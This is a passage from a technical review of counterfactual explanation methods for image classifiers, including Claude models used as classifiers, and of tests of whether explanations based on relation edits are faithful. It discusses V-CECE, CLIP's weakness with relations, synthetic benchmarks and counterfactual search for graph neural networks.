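| ConvNeXt | 95.4% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 4.91–5.86 |
| EfficientNet | 98.1% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 3.76–4.10 |
| Swin | 94.1% | 83.8% | 82.6% | 4.71–5.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 3.13–3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.6% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 2.44–3.10 |
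| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 3.03–3.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 98.2% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 3.78–4.37 |

Success rates don't separate Claude models from convolutional networks, since EfficientNet did better than Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the local rule. Spanos and colleagues nevertheless cite lower success rates for the networks as evidence that Claude classifies by concepts much as people do and that the networks don't. The range they give for the networks, 84.8% to 88.9%, is the range for DenseNet alone.

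The number of edits better separates the Claude models from the other classifiers. Without thinking, the Claude models needed about three edits, while most of the other classifiers needed about five. But EfficientNet needed about as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with thinking.

Part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage may come from its instructions. The prompt included the rule that the label depends on whether the car has to move or stop given its surroundings, and an instruction to pay attention to the semantics of each class. The other networks had to infer the rule from training examples. Claude also chose the order of the edits, but this is a less likely explanation because it needed the most edits under the local rule, where its choices had the most influence.

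White-box methods reached similar or higher success rates on the same task. ACE, which uses the classifier's gradients, changed the label for 99.9% of images while altering them very little. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, was between 1.0 and 1.6, compared with 82 to 99 for V-CECE with DenseNet. Spanos and colleagues reasonably object that users may not be able to tell from such subtle changes why the label changed. A similar objection is made to adversarial examples.

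### When people expected the label to change

In one picture labelled "stop", a car blocks the road. V-CECE removes the car in the first step, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changes its answer to "move", as people do. DenseNet changes its label only after six steps. By then the pavement on the left and a building on the right are gone, and the picture has an odd halo.

Spanos and colleagues showed 31 people sequences like this one. The participants marked the step at which "stop" should become "move", or said that no step was enough, and judged whether the picture had severe visual defects.

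| Classifier | Edits until the classifier changed its label | Edits until people expected the change | Pictures judged visually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
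| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

For every classifier, people expected the label to change earlier than it did, but the study's design practically ensured this. Each sequence ended when the classifier changed its label, so nobody could mark a later step. Someone who thought the scene needed more edits could only answer "none of the above", and Spanos and colleagues don't explain how they counted those answers. The size of the gap is more informative, at 3.0 edits for DenseNet and 5.1 for ConvNeXt but only 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

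The appendix describes different step counts. For example, it says that DenseNet never needed more than five steps under two of the three rules, and that one step was the most common number overall. These counts can't average 5.22 but could average 2.21, so they probably describe the people's answers.

The text also misstates the result for picture quality. It says that 59.7% of the DenseNet counterfactuals are visually incorrect, but the table lists 59.71% as the share that are visually correct. The appendix confirms the table's version, since its shares of correct images are 64.58% for the local rule, 57.89% for the global rule and 56.67% for the combined rule, which average 59.71%. About 40% of the DenseNet images therefore had defects.

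The mistake matters because Spanos and colleagues use the figure to argue that DenseNet works at a different semantic level from people. They suggest that it ignores the meaningful edits and changes its label once the picture has deteriorated. But according to the correct figure, most of the DenseNet pictures still looked fine when the label changed. The argument is stronger for ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, because about two thirds of their pictures had defects.

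Even then, the defects may be a by-product of the extra edits rather than the reason for the new label. In one sequence, the program removes the car ahead, then buildings, and a black object appears in the upper right of the picture before the label changes. In another, the label changes when a street light replaces a tree. DenseNet could be responding to the black object or the street light, the amount of open sky, or traces of the repainting. On the project's web page, Spanos and colleagues call the final picture in their convolutional-network example "an adversarial example that fits the label". If the picture is adversarial, the list of edits doesn't explain its new label.

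A control experiment could help to distinguish these possibilities. One could repaint areas of the same size without changing the kind of object, for instance by replacing a building with a similar building, and count how often the label changes anyway. Spanos and colleagues report no such control, so part of every success rate could come from the repainting itself.

They also look for biases by counting which edits were most common for each classifier. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common edits from "stop" to "move" removed cars, poles, streetlights and people. For Claude 3 Haiku, vegetation replaced streetlights, which they regard as a mistaken association. They describe the edits for the convolutional networks as sporadic and infer that these networks are partly random. Yet DenseNet was no less consistent than Claude 3 Haiku, judging by the importance scores of concepts. The highest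 score is 0.23 for both, and 39 concepts have a nonzero score for Haiku, compared with 35 for DenseNet.

### Everyday scenes

Spanos and colleagues also ran V-CECE on the random set of Visual Genome images from *Structure Your Data*. With a classifier that they call a ResNet18, the label changed after an average of 2.5 edits under each of the three rules, with success rates of 96% to 98%. With Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as classifiers, it took 2.1 to 3.0 edits on average. The two retrieval methods, concept sets and the graph network, list about 12 edits.

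The 12 edits are only node edits. Dimitriou and colleagues counted almost 20 when they included edge edits. Excluding those makes sense here because V-CECE doesn't edit edges. Spanos and colleagues skipped the dense set, whose graphs have more relations per object, because it would add nothing for a method that ignores relations.

V-CECE starts with a list of edits that is presumably about as long as the retrieval methods' lists and stops once the label changes. It makes fewer edits because it stops early, not because it finds a shorter path to the other photograph. Its result suggests that about four fifths of the edits in a typical retrieved explanation aren't needed to change the label, which is evidence against reading the complete list as the reason for a decision.

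Three details make the comparison less exact. Dimitriou and colleagues obtained their figures with a ResNet50, but Spanos and colleagues list the same figures under ResNet18, so the comparison may involve different classifiers. Success is also defined as flipping the classifier's label. When the only labels are "stop" and "move", any flip reaches the target class, but a scene classifier with many labels could change from "bedroom" to a label other than the target. Finally, the people in the survey judged only driving scenes, so there is no similar check on the quality of these pictures.

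For images that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified as bedrooms, V-CECE's summary has 12 edits with nonzero importance, compared with 121 for concept sets. Spanos and colleagues regard the shorter summary as less noisy. Some of this reduction is automatic, because fewer edits per image leave fewer different edits to count.

### Keeping the rest of the picture fixed

If an edit changes only one part of an image, a change of label is easier to attribute to that part. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) presents a method that confines all changes to a chosen region. In its main example, a classifier correctly recognises a jay, and changing either of two regions switches the label to the target class, "bulbul". The same decision has two explanations, each showing that a change within its region was enough, since everything outside that region stayed fixed.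 However, the method is white-box, and someone still has to name what changed inside the region.

STEEX (2022), a white-box method, uses semantic masks, which record what kind of object each pixel belongs to. The mask keeps the layout of the scene fixed while STEEX changes the appearance of regions such as the road or the cars. Spanos and colleagues list a 99.5% success rate for it on the driving scenes. OCTET (2023) represents a scene as separate objects, each with its own position and appearance, so it can move a car as well as recolour it. Moving an object can change what it is next to or in front of, which brings OCTET closer to relation edits, though neither method starts from a list of named relations.

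In an image editor based on scene graphs, the user changes a node or an edge, and the program produces a picture to match. *Semantic Image Manipulation Using Scene Graphs* (2020) introduced this task with a system called SIMSG, which can change both objects and the relations between them. Training it doesn't require pairs of pictures from before and after an edit, which would be hard to collect. Early systems of this kind first turned the graph into a layout of where everything goes, then turned the layout into an image.

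Newer systems use diffusion models. In *SGEdit* (2024), a language model analyses the scene and directs the edits, and a diffusion model carries them out after learning what the individual objects look like. A system from 2023 predicts a box around the part of the picture that has to change and repaints only that box, much as V-CECE does. *SimGraph* (Vo et al., 2026) generates new images and edits existing ones in a single system. *VENUS* (2026) uses noise inversion to find the noise from which a diffusion model would recreate the original picture, then generates the edited version from that noise.

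These systems produce the picture a user asks for and don't explain classifiers. But one of them could replace the repainting step in V-CECE, which could then test relation edits as well as concept edits.

### From "beside" to "riding"

Suppose a picture shows a man standing beside a bike, and the edit changes the relation to "riding". Only one label changes in the graph, but in the picture the man has to move onto the saddle, bend his legs and reach for the handlebars. His body now hides the saddle and part of the frame, and the generator has to fill in the street that he was hiding before. The bike may also have to come off its stand.

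Some of these changes are also edits to the graph. The man is no longer standing on the street, so the edge between them has to be removed. The seat may disappear from the graph, as it often did in the experiment with pedestrians and drivers. If an edit replaces one edge and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged, the resulting graph may not match any realistic picture.

If the classifier then changes its label from "pedestrian" to "driver", it could be responding to the relation, but also to the bent legs, the hidden saddle, the man's height in the picture or the empty space where he stood. All of these usually accompany riding, so separating their effects takes more than one edited picture. It requires controlled tests that vary the relation while holding as much else as possible constant.

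V-CECE erases the whole masked area and fills it from a text prompt. If it repainted the man this way, the new rider might have different clothes or a different build, so the edit would change an object as well as a relation. An editor like SGEdit, which learns what the man looks like, is more likely to redraw the same man in a new pose.

Some relations are easier to edit. Moving a cup from beside a plate to behind it changes the cup's position and what the cup hides, but the cup can keep its shape. A first test of relation edits would therefore be easier to interpret with rigid objects and spatial relations than with people and actions.

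### Does the edited picture have to be plausible?

Generated counterfactuals often contain only part of the difference between two classes, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. Dimitriou and colleagues object to partial edits because they can produce combinations of attributes that the target class never has. Their main example comes from the region-swapping method in *Making Heads or Tails*, where a striped wing turns a Gray Catbird into a Mockingbird. They list nine pairs of attributes that occur together in the edited catbird but in no Mockingbird in the dataset. In a second example, removing the brown from a Black-billed Cuckoo's crown turns the bird into a Yellow-billed Cuckoo, and they list eleven such pairs.

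None of the nine pairs involves the striped wing, and none of the eleven involves the crown. According to Dimitriou and colleagues, the edited bird keeps all its other features, so the original bird already had every one of these pairs. The lists show that a catbird with one change still looks mostly like a catbird, not that the edit created an impossible bird. A real, unedited catbird that the classifier mistook for a Mockingbird could fail the same test. Showing that the edit itself is implausible would require evidence that striped wings never occur with some other feature the bird has.

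Some of the pairs may also reflect annotation errors. Two of the cuckoo pairs include a size of three to five inches, but these cuckoos are about a foot long.

Dimitriou and colleagues connect their objection to actionability. Actionability matters to a loan applicant, who needs to know everything she would have to change. But no one can use a list of edits, even a complete one, to turn a catbird into a mockingbird. Someone reading an explanation of how a bird was classified usually wants to understand the classifier, perhaps to find out whether it has learned the right features.

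For that purpose, a partial edit can be more informative than a complete one. A classifier that needs only the stripes to change its prediction can overlook the catbird's grey breast, and listing every difference between the two species would hide this fault. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that counterfactuals are valuable because they reveal the changes a model responds to most strongly.

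V-CECE takes this side of the dispute in practice, although four of its six authors also worked on *Structure Your Data*. It stops after two or three of about twelve edits, so its pictures may well contain combinations of objects that appear in no image of the target class.

Plausibility still matters to some extent. As Freiesleben argued for pixel searches, a classifier extrapolates badly on inputs unlike its training images, so its response to a very strange picture may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary ones. A catbird with striped wings combines ordinary parts in an unusual way, and a real photograph could contain something similar. But a street with a halo and half-erased buildings has defects unlike anything in a normal photograph. If a label changes only after such defects appear, the list of edits is a poor guide to how the classifier treats real streets.

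## When is an edit to a relation faithful to the classifier?

Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a man standing beside a bike "pedestrian", and the explanation is that the label would have been "driver" if he had been riding the bike. The explanation is faithful if changing "beside" to "riding" is what changes this classifier's output. Faithfulness can be tested in four ways, each stricter than the one before, and an explanation can pass the less strict tests even if the classifier ignores relations.

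### Four tests

Let f be the classifier, x the query image, x′ the counterfactual image, E the list of edits, and E(x) the query image after those edits.

- **Validity:** the counterfactual has another label, f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- **Sufficiency:** the edits change the label of the query image itself, f(E(x)) ≠ f(x).
- **Necessity:** if any one edit is left out, the label stays the same.
- **Relation sensitivity:** the output changes when the relation changes while the objects, background and style stay the same.

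Validity and sufficiency are the same test for a generated counterfactual, because x′ is E(x), but they are separate tests for a retrieved one, because x′ is a different photograph.

An edit can fail the necessity test even though the classifier responds to it. For example, putting the man on the bike and giving him a helmet may each be enough to change the label to "driver". The label still changes if either edit is left out, so neither is necessary. This means that the list of edits is too long, which can be fixed by dropping one of the two and testing the rest again.

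An edit can also pass the necessity test because it changes something other than the relation. An edit that puts the man on the bike also bends his legs, and the classifier may be responding to the bent legs. The test of relation sensitivity therefore compares pairs of images that differ in the relation and as little else as possible. If p is the classifier's score for "driver", one can measure relation sensitivity as the average of |p(riding) − p(beside)| over many such pairs. Scores are better than labels for this test because a relation can raise a score from 0.55 to 0.95 without changing the label.

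Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates the principle with a study of hiring. Professors received applications for a lab manager job that were identical except for the name, "John" or "Jennifer", and were more likely to favour John. The name must therefore have caused the difference. Unlike the name on an application, a relation in a picture can rarely be changed without altering something else.

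### Two classifiers with the same explanation

An explanation dataset might contain 500 photographs in which everyone riding a bike is on asphalt and everyone standing beside one is on paving stones. A classifier that responds to riding and one that responds to the texture of asphalt would agree on the label of every photograph.

Graph retrieval uses only those labels from the classifier, so both classifiers have the same candidates, the same nearest photograph and the same list of edits. If the list includes changing "beside" to "riding", that edit correctly explains the riding classifier but not the texture classifier. Better graphs, edit costs or search algorithms can't fix this, because none of them adds information about the classifier.

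A single explanation depends on even fewer labels. If the retrieved photograph is the seventh nearest to the query, the explanation depends on eight labels: those of the query, the six nearer photographs and the retrieved photograph. The classifier could label the other 492 photographs in any way without affecting the explanation.

The same limit applies to concept-set retrieval. The early version that divides each distance by the change in the classifier's output does slightly better, since it can distinguish two classifiers that agree on labels but differ in confidence. It would still give the same explanations for two classifiers with the same scores on the dataset.

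This also affects how to read Dimitriou and colleagues' conclusion that the students who learned to tell bird species apart in their study understood the classifier's reasoning. The students would have seen the same photographs, graphs and edits for any other classifier that gave the dataset the same labels, however it arrived at them.

A defender of retrieval can reply that the dataset was badly chosen, as the title *Choose your Data Wisely* suggests. If we add a photograph of a man standing beside a bike on asphalt, the riding classifier labels it "pedestrian" and the texture classifier labels it "driver", so their explanations can now differ. If the graphs don't record the surface, the new photograph has the same graph as the query, and the texture classifier's explanation is an empty list of edits. The empty list is useful because it shows the user that the classifier responds to something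 outside the graph. If the graphs do record the surface, the explanation can name it.

The reply works when someone already suspects the texture and can find the right photographs. Collecting more photographs at random is less reliable. If one photograph in 1,000 breaks the link between riding and asphalt, a random set of 500 has a 61% chance of including none. A set of 100,000 would include about 100, but each would affect only the explanations of queries with similar graphs. However large the dataset is, other pairs of classifiers will agree on every photograph in it and differ on images outside it.

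That last limit applies to any test on a finite number of images, including generated ones. But an experimenter who suspects that the classifier relies on the texture can generate an image that distinguishes the two classifiers, instead of having to find a photograph that does.

Research on text offers a middle course. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) obtains approximate counterfactuals in two ways from CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews with concept labels. In the first, annotators edited a review to reach a stated goal, such as making the judgment of the food negative. In the second, a program looked for an existing review that differed from the original in only one concept label.

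The equivalent for images would be to accept only photographs whose graphs differ from the query's by one relation. Such pairs would be much better evidence than the usual retrieved counterfactual, but they must be rare, since explanations for the dense Visual Genome set averaged about 12 edits. Even a matched pair would differ in whatever the annotators left out.

### Which methods can pass which tests

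The table applies the four tests to the methods described so far. "Can pass" means that the method allows the test, not that anyone has carried it out.

| Method | Validity | Sufficiency | Necessity | Relation sensitivity | Evidence about the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-vector edits | No image to label | Can pass, on activations | Can pass, by leaving out one concept at a time | Only with a vector for the relation | Ranked a planted concept in the top three for 95% of mistakes |
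| Concept-set retrieval | Always passes | Not tested | Not tested | Only with matched photographs and relations in the descriptions | Found a planted colour bias in synthetic scenes |
| Graph retrieval | Always passes | Not tested | Not tested | Only with matched photographs | None beyond the labels |
| Generated concept edits (V-CECE) | Passes when the label changes | Passes when the label changes | Can pass, by undoing edits | No relation edits | Changed the label for 81% to almost 100% of driving scenes |
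| Generated relation edits | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass, if the rest stays fixed | Editors exist, but their designers built them for other purposes |

Graph retrieval gives the most detailed explanations but has the weakest evidence that they are faithful, because neither its scores nor its surveys involved the classifier's response to an edit.

Abid and colleagues have much better evidence for their concept vectors, but only for objects, settings and textures. The faults they planted were also of these kinds, such as snow or a bed, so the experiment could not show whether the method would recover a planted relation. The region swaps in *Making Heads or Tails* pass the sufficiency test by construction. The table omits them because the swapped regions have no names, so the test can't show which relation, if any, a region contained.

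### Why relation edits are harder to verify

Relation edits can express far more than object removals. A scene with a man, a bike and a street has three objects to remove, but it has six ordered pairs of objects, which allow 300 triples with a vocabulary of 50 relations. The man could be riding, pushing, carrying or repairing the bike, and the list of objects would be the same each time. Each of these possibilities is a separate claim about the classifier and needs its own picture.

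Changing a relation is harder to check than removing an object. An object occupies a particular area, so the editor can leave all the pixels outside that area untouched, and a person or an object detector can check whether the object is gone. A relation has no area of its own, so the editor has to move or redraw at least one of the objects to change it. Someone then has to judge whether the result counts as, for example, "riding".

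Image generators add a further difficulty because they insert relations that nobody requested, which *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls relation hallucination. A request for a man and a dog may consistently produce a man walking the dog on a leash, and a request for a child and a book often produces a child reading. The paper distinguishes this from relation misalignment, where the generator gets a requested relation wrong. Either error can spoil a test. If a generator tends to put people on bikes, a picture meant to show a man near a bike may show him on it, which is the relation under test.

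Generators have become better at following explicit instructions. *GenOlympiad* (2026) includes a request for a still life with exactly eight objects and eight relations, including an eraser inside a bowl and a phone leaning against a bottle. GPT-Image-2 drew it correctly and Seedream failed. This is a single example with rigid objects, and GPT-Image-2 composed the picture from scratch, whereas a faithfulness test has to change one relation in an existing picture and keep the rest.

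Another model could check many edited pictures by comparing each one with a caption such as "a man riding a bike", but this works only if that model itself responds to relations.

### Models that match images with text

A contrastive vision-language model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP is the best-known example. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reported that such models were often insensitive to word order and relations, so a caption worked much like an unordered collection of words. The benchmark Winoground showed the same weakness with pairs of captions that contain the same words in different orders.

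*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) later located the problem more precisely, in the comparison between image and text rather than in either encoder alone.

*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about left and right. Its exact counterfactuals mirror the image horizontally and change only the relation word in the caption. Models trained with these pairs encoded left and right in their image vectors as well as any encoder in the study. But when they had to choose among four options by image-text similarity, their accuracy was 22.1% to 26.6%, and guessing would give 25%.

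The study also measured how closely the directions that carry spatial information in the image vectors align with those that carry relation words in the text vectors. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction), alignment was at most 0.044 in the newly trained models and 0.083 in thirteen public encoders. The image vectors contain the spatial information, but the usual comparison with text can't use it.

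*Can the Parts Fool the Test?* (2026) shows that a test can easily miss this weakness. CLIP chose the right caption at least 99.7% of the time when the objects in the picture were enough to identify it. In a stricter version, both objects were present and only the stated relation was false, judged by the positions and sizes of their bounding boxes. CLIP's accuracy ranged from 49.5% to 76.3%, where guessing gives 50%. It did best on relative size and was near chance on left and right. It was also near chance when only the relation between the same two objects changed, and training a small additional comparison on its vectors raised this accuracy to only 59.9%.

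A classifier that compares the image vector from a model like CLIP with the text "a man to the left of a bike" will probably respond very little to left and right, but one that adds a trained layer to the same image encoder could respond to them strongly. CLIP's similarity score might therefore confirm that the man and the bike are both present in an edited picture, but it is poor evidence that the edit changed their relation.

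Comparing images with images doesn't solve the problem either. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) reports that existing image-similarity models fail to capture relational similarity, which it defines as a correspondence between the internal relations of two pictures, even if their visible attributes differ. In one of its examples, the Earth's crust, mantle and core correspond to a peach's skin, flesh and pit. Such analogies are more abstract than scene-graph relations such as "riding" or "on". The paper measures relational similarity with a vision-language model fine-tuned on 114,000 images, with captions that describe the logic of a scene without naming its contents.

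*ReMAP* (2026) tested a model that generates answers to questions about images, rather than a classifier, on 192 pairs of images that show a part and a whole. One condition changed an image's role, meaning its relation to the other image, without changing any of its pixels. The other changed the image's appearance but kept its role the same. *ReMAP* measured each effect as the total-variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the change, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1. Changing the role had a larger effect than changing the appearance, by 0.048 (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.073).

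That difference is small, and it concerns a relation between two images rather than between two objects in one image. But the design includes the kind of control that V-CECE lacked.

### Image classifiers and the arrangement of parts

Results for vision-language models don't automatically apply to a classifier trained only to assign labels. Such a classifier isn't given captions, so it can't mix up their words, but its predictions can still be insensitive to how the contents of a picture are arranged.

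Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 models on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. The two pictures in a pair, for example a wolf and an elephant, differ only in how the patches are arranged. A model scores a point if it recognises both pictures, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

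The scores varied widely. An ordinary vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, one of the same size trained with text, scored 77.8%. Yet their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, was almost equal, at 76.4% and 75.0%. BagNet, whose units respond only to small areas of the image, scored near chance, which suggests that the models weren't relying on clues at the edges of the patches.

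Two real models can have almost the same accuracy on a standard test and still differ greatly in how they respond to arrangement, so the example of two classifiers with the same explanation is not purely hypothetical. Because the models' predictions differ on some images, retrieval might distinguish them, but accuracy alone would not.

Doshi and colleagues also limited which patches could exchange information inside DINOv2, which was trained without labels and scored 61.1%. Restricting each patch to its near neighbours in the middle layers sharply reduced the score, while restricting it to distant patches made little difference. High scores therefore seem to depend on comparing distant parts of the picture. Recognising many relations between objects probably requires such comparisons too, but making them doesn't show that a model recognises relations. A model could learn the shape of a wolf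 by comparing its ears and legs, which belong to one object, without learning the difference between riding a bike and standing beside one.

### Synthetic scenes with known rules

Relations between separate objects are easier to control in synthetic scenes. CLEVR, the basis of many of these datasets, consists of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), each image comes with an exact scene graph that includes relations such as "left of" and "behind". An experimenter can change one relation and render the image again, without using an image editor to infer what was behind an object.

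CLEVR-Hans, the dataset with the grey cubes, comes from *Right for the Right Concept* (2020). A convolutional network scored 99.6% on images with the planted clues and 70.3% on images without them. The clues are the colour of a cube and the material of a sphere, so an explanation that changes only concepts could identify both.

In the larger version, one of the seven classes is defined by a relation between objects: a small cyan object is in front of two red ones. Even in this class, the planted clue is a shape, since the cyan object is always a cube during training. A network could also learn to detect a cyan object and two red ones regardless of their positions, and it would make mistakes only when those objects appeared in another class in a different arrangement. A better test of relation edits would plant the relation itself, for instance by placing a cube in front of a sphere in every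 training image of a class and placing the two at random in the test images.

*V-LoL* (Helff, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing sensitivity to relations. Its images show toy trains, which a rule labels eastbound or westbound. A train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car, or if a barrel is somewhere behind a golden vase. The researchers trained three networks on 1,000 images, then took westbound trains with the barrel in front of the vase. Swapping the two loads makes these trains eastbound under the rule, although the objects stay the same.

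Accuracy fell after the swap, from 85% to 30% for ResNet18, and Helff and colleagues conclude that such changes easily fool the networks. But the swap also changed the correct answer, so a network that ignored the order of the loads would have given the same answers as before, and its accuracy would have fallen from 85% to 15%. The share of trains that each network called eastbound therefore shows the effect of the swap more clearly. The table also includes a second experiment, in which the researchers removed all the roofs from eastbound trains that still had the vase in front of the barrel.

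| Network | Before swapping loads | After swapping loads | Before removing roofs | After removing roofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.6% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 29.4% |
| EfficientNet | 15.9% | 45.9% | 99.7% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer | 20.6% | 49.5% | 98.9% | 51.1% |

The swap raised the share by 15 percentage points for ResNet18 and by about 30 for the other two, so all three networks seem somewhat sensitive to the relation, though far less than the rule requires. Removing the roofs, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, had a much larger effect, at 48 to 70 points. After either change, only the order of the loads makes the train eastbound, and the networks classified it as eastbound about equally often.

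For ResNet18, an explanation such as "the barrel moves behind the vase" would therefore match the rule but fail the sufficiency test for most of these trains. The swap must be visible in the images, because αILP, which learns logical rules about detected objects, answered correctly every time.

These figures varied widely between repeated training runs, especially for EfficientNet. With 10,000 training images, all three networks became much more accurate at the basic task, so they might also respond more strongly to the swap. A network could also respond to the swap without comparing the positions of the two loads, if it had learned to look for a vase near the front of the train.

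A newer dataset has a similar problem. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of images. Each image has two shapes, one always in the centre and the other to its left, to its right, above it or below it. Moving the outer shape changes the relation and keeps both objects. But a shape to the left of the central square is also on the left side of the image, so a model could answer correctly without comparing the two shapes. Placing the pair in different parts of the image would separate relation from position.

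Other recent datasets contain more kinds of rule. Bongard-Forge100k, from *RuleForge* (2026), has 62 basic rules, including containment and contact between objects, and a program that checks whether a scene satisfies a rule. An experimenter could use this program to confirm that an edit changes the correct answer. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) uses three datasets of real-world images, including COCOLogic for logical rules and Bongard-HOI for how people interact with objects. Bongard-HOI comes closest to covering relations like riding a bike, but its task is to infer a rule from a few examples, whereas a faithfulness test needs pairs of images that differ in one relation.

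The term "relation" also doesn't always refer to spatial arrangement. In CLEVR-Logic, from *LogicCBMs* (2025), the relations are logical operations on which objects are present, such as whether a scene contains both a cube and a sphere. A classifier could follow such rules perfectly using a list of the objects without their positions.

### A two-by-two test

Comparing "beside" with "riding" shows how much the output changes, but the man's posture changes along with the relation. Adding two pictures without the bike, one with the man standing and one with him in a riding position, helps separate the two effects. There is no relation between man and bike in these pictures, so the lower row of the table shows the effect of posture alone.

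The scores below are invented. They are the probabilities that two imaginary classifiers give to "driver".

| | Relation classifier: standing | Relation classifier: riding | Posture classifier: standing | Posture classifier: riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With bike | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Without bike | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

With the bike present, changing the relation from "standing beside" to "riding" raises both classifiers' scores from 0.30 to 0.90, so the relation effect measured from this single pair of pictures is 0.60 for both. If "driver" requires a score above 0.5, each picture also gets the same label from both classifiers.

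The classifiers differ in the lower row, where the bike is absent. There, the change in posture raises the relation classifier's score by 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 and the posture classifier's by 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Subtracting each increase from that classifier's relation effect leaves 0.45 for the relation classifier and 0 for the posture classifier. For the posture classifier, the whole effect comes from the man's posture, so "beside becomes riding" would be an unfaithful explanation of its output, even though the edit is sufficient.

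The object effect is the difference between the rows. For the relation classifier, adding the bike raises the score by 0.20 when the man is standing and by 0.65 when he is in the riding position, an average of 0.425. For the posture classifier, it adds 0.20 in both cases. An explanation that said only "add a bike" would hide how heavily the relation classifier's response depends on the man's position.

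Repeating the calculation with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a useful check because differences between probabilities shrink near 0 and 1. On this scale, the remainder is about 1.95 for the relation classifier and still 0 for the posture classifier. With other numbers, the two scales could disagree, which would make the conclusion less secure.

The hardest picture to make is the man in a riding position without a bike. He would appear to be sitting in mid-air, and classifiers extrapolate badly on such unfamiliar inputs. Seating him on a low wall would look more natural, but would add a new object and a new relation. The problem hardly arises for a cup beside or behind a plate, because the cup looks normal in either place once the plate is removed.

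The experiment also needs to control for the effects of editing. All four pictures should go through the same editor, including the one that resembles the original, so that they all contain traces of repainting. It also helps to test a change that should be irrelevant, such as giving the man a different jacket. If the jacket changes the score by 0.10, a relation effect of 0.12 is weak evidence that the classifier uses the relation, but an effect of 0.60 is strong evidence.

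One scene is not enough, because its pictures may have peculiarities. Fifty scenes would need 200 queries, which is practical even for a model accessible only through an interface. If the interface returns labels without scores, each cell of the table can instead hold the share of scenes labelled "driver".

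## What changes when the classifier itself works on a scene graph?

The two-by-two test needs four edited pictures because the classifier takes pixels as input. Other classifiers have a perception stage g that turns the image x into a list of concepts or a scene graph, and a second stage h that predicts the class from that description, so the label is h(g(x)). αILP, the rule learner that classified every altered toy train correctly, works this way.

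With such a classifier, one can change "beside" to "riding" in the graph and rerun the second stage without redrawing the man's legs or the street behind him in the image. If E is the list of edits, the test compares h(E(g(x))) with h(g(x)), and the result is exact for the second stage.

A claim about pictures also depends on the perception stage, g. If someone photographed the man riding the bike, the label would be h(g(E(x))), where E(x) is the picture of the edited scene. This is guaranteed to equal h(E(g(x))), the label for the edited graph, only if g produces exactly that graph from the new picture.

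### Searching for a counterfactual graph

The second stage can be a graph neural network, which the Athens group used for retrieval but which is here the classifier to be explained. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) describes the usual search problem as finding the plausible graph that gets a different label with the fewest edits. Unlike in retrieval, this graph doesn't have to come from an existing photograph. The edits can still be meaningful to a user. In an example from *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a rejected credit card applicant learns which changes in her transaction relationships would get her accepted.

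Early methods only delete edges. CF-GNNExplainer and CF² adjust a weight on each existing edge to find edges whose removal changes the label. CF² also looks for edges that are enough to preserve the original label. Deleting a "riding" edge might change the label from "driver" to "pedestrian", but deletion can't make the reverse change if the classifier requires a "riding" edge for "driver".

Newer methods also add edges. RSGG-CE trains a generator to turn graphs of one class into graphs of another, while a second network is trained to distinguish the results from real graphs. D4Explainer uses a diffusion model, and GIST first moves to a graph in the other class and then back towards the original. GCFExplainer looks for changes that work for many graphs at once.

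### How the searches compare

Villia and colleagues compared these methods on seven graph classification datasets, four of them synthetic. In the simplest, each graph has about 25 nodes and contains either a ring of five nodes or a "house", and this pattern determines the class. They also tried a brute-force search through all combinations of up to two deletions and two additions. The table gives the share of graphs for which each method found a counterfactual and, for those graphs, the average number of edge edits.

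| Method | Ring or house | Molecules | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100%, 1.0 edits | 65%, 1.6 edits | 44%, 1.4 edits |
| CF² (deletions only) | 79%, 5.1 edits | 22%, 2.1 edits | 1%, 1.6 edits |
| RSGG-CE | 96%, 8.5 edits | 34%, 4.7 edits | 38%, 7.9 edits |
| D4Explainer | 88%, 36.7 edits | 90%, 10.5 edits | 82%, 8.2 edits |
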